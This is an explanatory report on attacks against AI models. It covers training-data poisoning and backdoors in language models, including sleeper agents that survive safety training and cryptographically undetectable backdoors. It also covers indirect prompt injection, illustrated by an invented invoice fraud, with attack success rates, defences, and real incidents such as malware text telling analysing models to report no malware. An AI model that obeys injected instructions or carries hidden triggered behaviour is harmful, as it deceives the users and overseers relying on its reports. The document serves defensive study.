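The researchers also tried a subtler effect than gibberish on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from many stages of training. They resumed training from such copies and added text that switched from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. At poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

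In one test, the researchers used batches made up entirely of poison, and the attack success rate was high after four of them, whether Pythia had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its normal training. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples. Thinly spread poison is more efficient, possibly because the model adjusts its weights only once per batch, so an attacker would probably need fewer. The test still shows that the number required is not fixed at 250 and varies with the behaviour and with how the poison is distributed.

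A poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard language tests. Its near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat right after the poisoning but soon recovered as training continued on clean text. The attack success rate fell only slowly during that training. Poisoning a model early in training can therefore leave a more precise backdoor, which is harder to find by accident.

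The researchers also planted backdoors through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

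attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k).

To keep the success rate the same as n grows, k has to rise only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds

ln(ln 50,000 / ln 500) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5

poisoned examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this is best taken as a sign of how little the clean data matters. The learning rate mattered more. When they lowered it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A backdoor that made a fine-tuned model drop its usual refusals likewise depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

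### Whether 250 documents can ruin any model

The models in the study wrote normally until the tag appeared, and few users would ever type it. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin any language model, though it is often read that way.

The study also doesn't show that the attack works on "any" model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading models, and that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data. It concludes that the result makes poisoning of the training data more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model. Anthropic has the same reservations, and adds that earlier work found behaviours such as writing insecure code harder to plant than gibberish. Commercial developers also often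 train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Doubling the training text made no difference to the smaller models, but that is limited evidence of what would happen with fifty times as much.

The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider would first have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. The previous section estimated the chance of success at about 0.13% per attempt for comments on websites. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data the attacker's main difficulty. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer.

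A backdoor from pretraining must also survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document study, write that they did not assess this under realistic conditions, and the backdoor nearly disappeared when they tried a simplified version of that training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as evidence that such backdoors survive. Zhang's team had earlier found that a backdoor for producing gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion weights, but that backdoors meant to stop a model from refusing requests mostly didn't.

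Two studies from the previous section suggest further limits, though neither repeated the experiment on larger models. The opinions that Graf and colleagues planted mostly didn't survive instruction tuning, but they had no trigger, so ordinary training examples may have counteracted them in a way that such examples can't counteract a rare tag. The general damage that Halder and colleagues measured varied with model size, so the near-constant number rule shouldn't be applied to all poisoning.

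The study shows that a developer can't count on a huge training set to dilute a few hundred poisoned documents, at least for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion weights.

### Tampered models in the supply chain

An attacker without access to somebody else's training data can instead add a backdoor to a finished model and share it. Many companies build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, alter and upload again. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and because their weights already differ from the originals, an added backdoor would be hard to spot.

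In July 2026, news outlets reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep, had demonstrated how to poison an open-weight AI model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which relays a report by The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript conventions, even against explicit instructions. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on another person's machine. The work reportedly took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars.

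The cost figure has weaker support than the wide coverage suggests. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a 10 July essay on the same danger, describes no experiment and gives no cost. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a digest of security news, dates The Register's report to 16 July. The figure rests on press accounts of what Paxton-Fear did, not on a paper with methods and measurements. Its order of magnitude is plausible because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, and 20 examples were enough in one of the GPT-3.5 tests.

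It is also unclear whether she planted a backdoor in the strict sense. In Digital Trends' account, the model "reliably" produced vulnerable code, which sounds like a permanent flaw that ordinary testing could find. By contrast, the French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions.

A test by a security company fits the definition better. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada reports fine-tuning a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs, each time by training a small set of added weights. The models inserted malicious code only when they worked on particular software projects, so the context was the trigger. With a trigger like this, the attacker doesn't need to act again, because the victim supplies it by doing his normal work.

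Semgrep argues that buyers can't check for such tampering because a model, unlike an ordinary program, is opaque. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the available detection methods need access to a model's internals, so open weights make an audit possible, while customers of a closed model have to trust the provider. It adds that a tampered copy has a different cryptographic fingerprint from the original. A bank can rule out changes made along the way by comparing a downloaded model's fingerprint with the one the developer published.

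A fingerprint doesn't help if the backdoor was already there when the developer published the model. Semgrep compares this with a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler translates source code into a form computers can run, and Thompson's secretly added a backdoor to what it translated, including later versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code. Semgrep suggests having an independent party retrain the model from verified data, but few organisations could afford this for a large model, and most developers don't publish their data.

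Semgrep also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, since a good backdoor would leave little evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. The attacker in their proof trains the model himself, like the bank's supplier, and so has much more power than someone who plants text on the web.

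One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision to the one the attacker wants. Otherwise it does nothing. At the bank, the thief could hide both parts in a long payment reference.

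A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a payment on which the tampered and original models differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can do that. Even someone who sees a few payments that trigger the backdoor can't make new ones. Unlike ordinary learned models, this backdoor has a counterpart to a cipher's key.

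Someone with the weights might notice the extra component, so the team also proved a stronger result for a training method called random Fourier features, which draws a model's first layer at random and trains only what comes after it. The attacker draws that layer from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden direction known only to him. Even with all the weights and the training data, a tester could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

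Both proofs depend on unproven assumptions, though most modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The stronger result covers simple models trained in specific ways, not the large language models that companies sell. It also does not show that real attackers build such backdoors. A model that learned from 250 documents to write gibberish contains no signature scheme, and a tester might well find its trigger.

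An owner may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the signature sits in the last decimal places of some numerical features, the bank can destroy it by rounding those features.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can search for an unknown trigger by looking for one short addition that pushes many different inputs towards the same output. The calculation resembles the gradient attacks on altered inputs, except that a single change has to work for all the inputs. In a backdoored model, a surprisingly small addition may be enough. Text makes the search harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A scanner by Liu's team therefore lets each position hold a weighted mixture of words, uses gradients to adjust the weights, and then picks out the most likely trigger words.

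But the search can also find false triggers. The single changes that Moosavi-Dezfooli's team found work on networks without any backdoor, so a successful addition may only reveal an ordinary weakness. The owner would want to fix that too, but he still wouldn't know whether anyone had tampered with the model.

The tester also has to know what effect to look for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports attempts to recover triggers from deliberately backdoored models. It assumes the defender knows the attacker's objective and has the weights but not the training data. Knowing the objective is a reasonable assumption for the bank, since a thief wants fraud to pass, but much less so for the owner of a general chatbot, because an attacker could want almost anything from it.

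Souly and colleagues list punctuation, sentence structure, writing style and references to events after the model's release as possible triggers. A filter that flags improbable words might catch a made-up trigger word, but it would also flag many genuine names, codes and typos. It would miss a trigger that consists of normal work on a particular project. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research on properties of backdoors in open-weight models as groundwork for a practical scanner.

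### Inspecting internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect signs that a backdoor is active. The strongest result comes from Anthropic, which tested probes on "sleeper agents", models its researchers had deliberately given backdoors. flyingpenguin reports that the probes gave a randomly chosen case with an active backdoor a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

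Such a probe can warn the owner when a trigger arrives during use, but inspecting the model earlier may reveal nothing because the backdoor isn't active. The result also comes from models whose makers knew exactly what backdoor they had planted.

Harabor and colleagues went further and tried to switch backdoors off. They took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights and pushed the activations in a chosen direction while the models ran. A direction built from the same questions that Anthropic had used for its probes worked no better than random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little use for it. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a pattern can reveal a behaviour without causing it.

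They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage such a push does to a model's written answers. An owner who checks a repaired model only with these tests may think the repair did no harm.

### Retraining

Further training can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found it. The table shows how the attack success rate changed when Souly and colleagues retrained some of their models.

| Model and backdoor | Further training | Attack success rate afterwards |
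|---|---|---|
| Pythia, switch to German | At least 1,700 steps on clean text | Fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how the poison had been mixed in |
| Pythia, switch to German | 2,000 examples answered in English | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to German | 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, loss of refusals | 100,000 clean examples | Near zero |

Training on clean text for 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, did less to remove the backdoor than 2,000 well-chosen examples did. This makes sense if clean text contains nothing that contradicts the backdoor. The chosen examples penalised German answers directly, so the owner had to know that unwanted German was the problem, but not what triggered it. The bank could do something similar by training on known frauds with many different references attached, all labelled "fraud".

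Results from other models are less encouraging. Hubinger's team, which built Anthropic's sleeper agents in 2024, found that the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this setting may be more realistic than their own. The research is also new. Daniel Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) calls 115 experiments by Huang's team, published in August 2026, the first systematic study of removing backdoors from language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

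Retraining can even make a backdoor harder to find. Hubinger's team searched for inputs that caused the unwanted behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely. It stopped misbehaving on those inputs but still responded to the trigger.

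## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A prompt is everything a language model receives before it answers. An injection is text in the prompt that the model treats as an instruction, although its operator did not intend it as one. The attacker only has to place text where the model will read it, so prompt injection works on an untampered model, whereas a backdoor requires someone to tamper with the model before its owner deploys it.

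In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text himself. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to print the shop's confidential instructions to it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a few fixed requests extracted more than 60% of such instructions from some models. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the text into something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The user is often the victim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this attacker needs no access to the conversation between the user and the model.

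### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises supplier invoices. The assistant's software joins the company's instructions and the invoice's text into a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. The same weights process every token, whoever wrote it, and no step checks who is entitled to give instructions.

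Developers mark the source of each part of a prompt and train models to give the operator's words priority. Because models learn to follow these marks from examples, they usually do, but not always.

Engineers have solved a similar problem in older technologies. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. In the 1980s the phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases can be vulnerable to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types text that the database runs as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command.

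In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a fix like the one for SQL injection. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction that databases already make between commands and data, but a language model only predicts the next token. David C concludes that it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely. OpenAI admitted the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

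A separate channel for instructions would also be hard to reconcile with what people want from an assistant. A user may ask it to do whatever is requested in the latest email from her manager. The assistant should ignore the same request in a stranger's email, and the wording alone doesn't show whether a request should be followed.

### An invoice addressed to the assistant

The company receives 400 invoices a month. The assistant summarises each one and recommends paying or querying it, and a clerk acts on the summaries.

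A fraudster emails a clerk a $4,800 invoice for repairs that nobody ordered. The clerk uses an AI assistant to summarize invoices, so the fraudster adds a line at the bottom, in very pale type, asking the assistant to report that the invoice matches an order and to recommend payment. The assistant's summary gives the correct sender and amount, but it also states that the invoice matches an order and recommends payment, so the clerk pays.

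The fraudster controlled the text of one document but had no access to the model, the company's instructions or the payment system. The model extracted the facts correctly, then followed the hidden instruction and wrote one false statement. It couldn't move money, so the loss also required a clerk who trusted the summary.

A program that looked up the order in the company's records would have found none and held the payment. This lookup is the most reliable check, because nothing written on the invoice can change the records. A clerk who opened the invoice might have missed the pale line but could still have asked who ordered the repairs. A second language model would be a weaker check if it read the same invoice, since the line might redirect that model too.

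The clerk had no warning because the summary looked normal. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this concealment in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a study of language-model agents with tools such as email or a web browser. Users could check the log of an agent's actions, but the logs are usually too long and complicated, so most people see only the final answer.

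### How injection differs from the other attacks

The forger in an earlier section altered his cheque until the model misjudged it, which is called evasion. The invoice assistant read the invoice correctly, but the fraudster redirected it from the company's task to his own. Making it better at reading invoices would not help, and might make it more likely to pick up instructions in pale type.

Some attacks resemble both evasion and injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The result is a wrong score, as in evasion, but the candidate gets it by giving the model an instruction. Fixing theFLAW means treating it as an injection, because the hidden line would work just as well on a model trained to judge qualifications more accurately.

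Injection also differs from poisoning training data because it doesn't change the model's weights. The assistant will summarise the next invoice normally, and the company can end the attack by deleting the document.

A programmer can fix a software injection flaw such as SQL injection by finding where code and data mix and separating them. The invoice assistant, however, works by mixing them. Ordinary English also has no punctuation mark that begins a command, so a filter has nothing specific to remove. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

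### Retrieval databases and memory

Many assistants search a database of documents and add the best matches to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the database may affect every user whose question retrieves it. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge base poisoning but classify it as indirect prompt injection. They cite Phantom, a method that used a single crafted document to achieve several different goals.

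Planting a document for an assistant to read is also called poisoning, but it differs from the data poisoning in the earlier section because nobody trains on the document and deleting it removes the fault. It counts as injection if the document orders the assistant to do something, such as recommend a certain supplier. If the document only states a false bank account number for a real supplier, the assistant is working as intended but repeating bad information, a mistake a careful clerk could also make. Training the model to ignore embedded orders doesn't prevent this, so the company has to control who can add documents.

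Assistants that save notes and add them to later prompts are a harder case. Suppose the hidden line on the invoice is an instruction to note that this supplier's bills need no checking. Next month the fraudster sends an invoice with no hidden text, and the assistant recommends payment because of its note. The effect lasts, as with poisoning, and the supplier's name works rather like the trigger of a backdoor. But the model's weights haven't changed, and the company can read the notes and delete the false one, which is far easier than finding a backdoor among billions of weights. If a developer later trains a model on the saved notes, though, the false note becomes poisoned training data, and deleting it no longer removes its effect.

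### How often injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues ran a large public competition with several AI developers and two government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer.

Later figures come mostly from developers and from Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which especially strong attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against some rival models. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*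 reports the newest figures, which come from Gray Swan's public tracker.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Added defence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | None described | 0.5% |
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | None described | 8.5% |
| Strong attacks (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1, 10 and 100 | None described | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
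| Operating a screen (VentureBeat) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | None; safeguards on | 78.6%; 57.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | Any that the public service includes | 20.0% |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | None; probes on | 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 of 40 |
| Web browsing (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | None; probes and action filter on | 11 of 129 scenarios; 0 of 129 |
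| Tracker (iAfrica) | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% |
| Tracker (iAfrica) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | Not stated | 94.3% |

The probes in the table check incoming text for signs of an injection, and the action filter blocks actions that look dangerous before the agent carries them out. The Opus 5 figures for coding and browsing are for the model with extended thinking, which means it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

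The two single-attempt figures for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of nine because the competition counted everything participants tried, including beginners' failures, while the other test used only strong attacks. Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if every strong attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success. In that case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some tasks probably resist nearly every attack while others fail after a few attempts, so an attacker gains more from finding a vulnerable task than from repeatedly attacking a resistant one.

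An attack's success also depends on where the model reads the injected text. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group chats worked on every model tested, while those in emails succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time. Newer or larger models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

These rates may overstate the danger because competitors saw the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas the fraudster with the invoice has to guess how the company's assistant works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. On the other hand, the Gray Swan benchmark reuses attacks collected earlier, and Anthropic warns that a model can withstand known attacks and still fail against new ones.

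Even an attack that rarely succeeds can be worthwhile for a criminal. The card thief in the first section paid 30 dollars per attempt, but emailing an invoice costs almost nothing. Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt on Opus 5. At that rate, a fraudster who emails a 4,800-dollar invoice to 500 companies can expect one payment on average, or 9.60 dollars per email, assuming that no later check stops it.

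### Training a model to resist

Developers train models on examples of injections and reward them for sticking to the user's task, which resembles adversarial training for image models. Some developers now automate the attacker too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such system, an attacking model trained through self-play.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The team retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 difficult tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in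 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection had more examples but didn't cover more kinds of attack.

One training method rewards an attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks.

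Training can make an agent less useful by teaching it to stop working whenever a document looks suspicious. The new method avoided this, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after retraining, up from 61.86%. Under one attack, PromptGuard, a detector used to filter out suspicious documents, blocked slightly more injections than the new method did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the detector also discarded the information the agent needed. If the invoice company used such a filter, a fraudster able to alter genuine invoices could make the company lose them by adding suspicious text.

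### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to restrict what they can achieve. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. One proposed rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more power than the stranger. Under this rule, an assistant that reads emails from anyone could not make payments or open confidential files while reading them.

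Vassilev and colleagues mention designs that give several models different permissions or let them handle untrusted material only through narrow interfaces. At the invoice company, one model could read the invoice and return only an order number and an amount. An ordinary program would reject anything in the wrong format, check both values against the company's records, and take the supplier's bank account from those records. Even if injections succeeded every time, the pale line could make the model return a wrong number but couldn't get a payment approved without an order.

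A narrow interface also limits what the assistant can do. Two numbers can't convey a supplier's note that half the goods will arrive late. Some genuine invoices also won't match an order, for instance after a partial delivery. If this happens with 40 of the 400 and each takes a clerk ten minutes, the company spends nearly seven hours a month on them. That seems worthwhile to protect payments. A narrow interface would be much harder to accept for an assistant meant to read and answer varied emails, because it would remove most of what makes the assistant useful. Such an assistant has to rely more on training, and its owner can limit the damage from an injection by requiring a person to approve any action that is hard to undo. The person needs to see the action itself, such as the payee and the amount, because an injection may have altered the assistant's description of it.

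## What criminals are known to have done

The card thief, the cheque forger and the invoice fraudster are invented, and researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on models they controlled. It is harder to find out what real criminals have done, because the evidence ranges from court judgments to a single remark in a company researcher's blog post.

### Four grades of evidence

A laboratory result shows that an attack works on a model the researchers set up themselves. In the spam-filter attack described earlier, for example, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the filter useless in 2008 with access to only 1% of the training messages. In a live demonstration, researchers attack a product that people use. An attempt in the wild is an attack by someone who isn't a researcher, whether or not it succeeds. An established crime is one that a court or an official body has confirmed.

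These grades measure how sure we can be that criminals do something, not how well anyone understands how it works. Laboratory researchers can often say exactly why a model failed, but a court has to establish who took the money and may never learn which part of the system failed to stop the thief.

MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public database of attacks on AI systems, held 68 case studies at the end of July 2026. MITRE labels 18 of them "incident" and nearly all the others "exercise", which usually means that researchers carried out the attack. Since May 2026, users can also filter the database's attack techniques by maturity (Cunningham, 2026).

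"Incident" is a broad label, and one of the 18 is a researcher's discovery that anybody could register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. By a rough count, only nine of the 18 involve somebody manipulating what a model learns, decides or reveals. At least two of the nine ended in convictions, and both were frauds against identity checks.

### Identity checks

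Two people in Shanghai got past the face check of a government tax platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they had been operating since 2018. They bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market, and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A specially prepared phone then sent the platform a video instead of its camera's view. The platform accepted the video, which let the pair's shell company issue false tax invoices to clients.

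The fraudsters did not need the model's weights or thousands of queries. The model that compares faces may have been right, as with a good deepfake. The weak part was the check for a live person, which relied on movements that an app could imitate and on a camera that the fraudsters controlled.

Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that both culprits went to jail, with fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about 10,800 dollars). According to Yuan (2021), they were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information and had used the same method to help other people get past checks in payment and security apps.

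The loss is usually given as about 77 million dollars, which is probably far too high. MITRE ATLAS states that the pair collected this sum, and AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in another database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the statement word for word. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) lists "losses of over $77 million". But the prosecutors' figure, 500 million yuan or about 76 million dollars, was the face value of the invoices. A false invoice lets a client claim an expense it never had, so the state loses only the tax on that amount, and the seller keeps a fee. If clients had used every invoice to avoid a 25% tax on profits, the state would have lost 125 million yuan. The South China Morning Post reports that the fraudsters themselves made "millions of yuan".

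The other conviction came from California. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits and received at least 3.4 million dollars, according to MITRE ATLAS. ID.me verified claimants by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie. The system correctly matched the two pictures, since both showed him, but wrongly accepted the licence as genuine. His sentence also covers a second fraud in New Jersey, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California.

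Early reports understated the amount stolen in this case. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* put it at roughly $900,000, from 78 claims, about 68 of which succeeded. The later figure is nearly four times as high.

The US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN (2024), has seen more reports of suspected deepfakes from banks since 2023. Its analysis shows that criminals opened accounts under false identities and used them to launder money from other frauds, but FinCEN only suspects that they made the identities with AI.

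In October 2024 the security firm Cato Networks reported that criminals were being sold a tool called ProKYC, which produces forged identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The report is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't link the tool to any particular theft. The same year, a team at iProov, which sells face verification, showed that live face-swapped video could get past checks on mobile phones, including checks that require the user to move.

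In some cases, criminals fool both a model and a person. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing resident who lost 430,000 yuan (about 60,000 dollars) in June 2021, although a face check was supposed to verify the transfer. A caller claiming to be a police officer had first persuaded her to move the money to a newly opened account. A better face check might have stopped the last step, but only after she had believed the caller.

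### Spam filters and malware scanners

Spammers have a reason to retrain the filters that block them, for instance by using many accounts to report spam as legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by Google's head of anti-abuse research, lists data poisoning as one of three main types of attack on classifiers. The most common form that Bursztein and his colleagues observed was "model skewing", in which attackers pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what the classifier accepts and rejects. This is credible evidence that attackers have tried to skew models, since Google can watch its own systems, but it doesn't prove that they succeeded.

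In 2016, users of the forum 4chan taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Nobody seems to have made money from the manipulation.

In 2020, the security firm McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays). Somebody had run a sample through a program that rewrites code and submitted many variants to VirusTotal, a database where people share suspicious files. Some variants couldn't run, but they still received the same label as the original. MITRE ATLAS classifies this as poisoning, presumably because such files can end up in the training data of malware scanners. But whoever submitted them may just have been trying out the program.

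The clearest real-world case of evasion dates from December 2022. In the logs of a commercial detector, the Norton Research Group found phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The makers of these pages had altered the brand logos by hand. The pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with known brands, but other models in the same detector flagged them based on different signs, such as the forms on the page.

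Researchers have evaded malware scanners more successfully than the one criminal in MITRE ATLAS who tried to do so by giving them written instructions. In 2019 the firm Skylight found that appending a single string to malicious files got them past Cylance's AI-based antivirus product. In 2021 Kaspersky's researchers got most of their altered files past one of the company's own models, although they knew only which features it used. In June 2025 Check Point found the criminal's attempt, a malware prototype called Skynet. It contained text telling any language model that analysed the file to report no malware. The text didn't work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware was unfinished.

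### Hidden text that steers recommendations

In MITRE ATLAS, all the cases of hidden text steering an assistant's recommendations are demonstrations by researchers. In August 2024 the firm Zenity sent an email to an organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, it gave the ones in the email and cited them as if they came from a trustworthy document. This resembles the invented invoice fraud, except that the employee would have sent a genuine payment to the wrong account. A year later, SafeBreach used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini assistant display promotions chosen by the attacker.

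Neither demonstration shows that criminals do this, and it would be hard to notice if they did. If a shop hides praise for its products on its website, a customer who buys them on an AI assistant's advice gets what he ordered and has no reason to complain.

The table compares the main cases.

| Case and date | Flaw used | Access needed | Known loss | Grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax invoices, Shanghai, from 2018 | Live-person check accepted a prepared video | A phone, bought photographs and personal details | Invoices worth 500 million yuan; tax lost unknown | Established crime | Zhu |
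| Unemployment benefits, California, 2020–2021 | Document check accepted forged licences | Stolen personal details | At least $3.4 million | Established crime | MITRE ATLAS |
| Bank accounts, United States, from 2023 | Identity checks accepted false documents | Personal details, real or invented | Accounts used for laundering | Confirmed by an official body; use of AI suspected | FinCEN |
| Model skewing, by 2018 | Classifier learns from data that outsiders supply | Ability to supply data | Unknown | Attempt in the wild | Bursztein |
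| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Non-working files got the ransomware label | Ability to submit files | None known | Attempt in the wild, motive unclear | MITRE ATLAS |
| Phishing logos, 2022 | One model misread altered logos | Control of the phishing page | None known; other models flagged the pages | Attempt in the wild | MITRE ATLAS |
| Skynet malware, 2025 | Language models may obey text in a file | Control of the file | None; the text failed in tests | Attempt in the wild | MITRE ATLAS |
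| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | Appended text changed the verdict | Control of the file | None | Live demonstration | MITRE ATLAS |
| Copilot bank details, 2024 | Assistant obeyed an email | Ability to send an email | None | Live demonstration | MITRE ATLAS |

### Crimes that only use AI

These cases differ from other crimes involving AI in that a model that made no mistakes would have prevented them. A perfect identity check, for example, would have stopped the man in the wig. It would not help a grandmother who hears a cloned voice on the phone, because she, not a model, decides whether to believe the caller. FinCEN describes such calls and cites a press report of a finance worker who paid out 25 million dollars after a video call with a deepfake of his company's chief financial officer. The loss was over seven times that in the California case, but the fraud did not depend on a flaw in a black-box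 model.

Other criminals use language models much as they would use any online service. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig found thieves using stolen credentials to run models on other people's paid accounts, and estimated that this could cost a victim up to 46,000 dollars a day. In 2025 Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model for commands to run on an infected computer. They attributed it to APT28, a Russian state-backed group.

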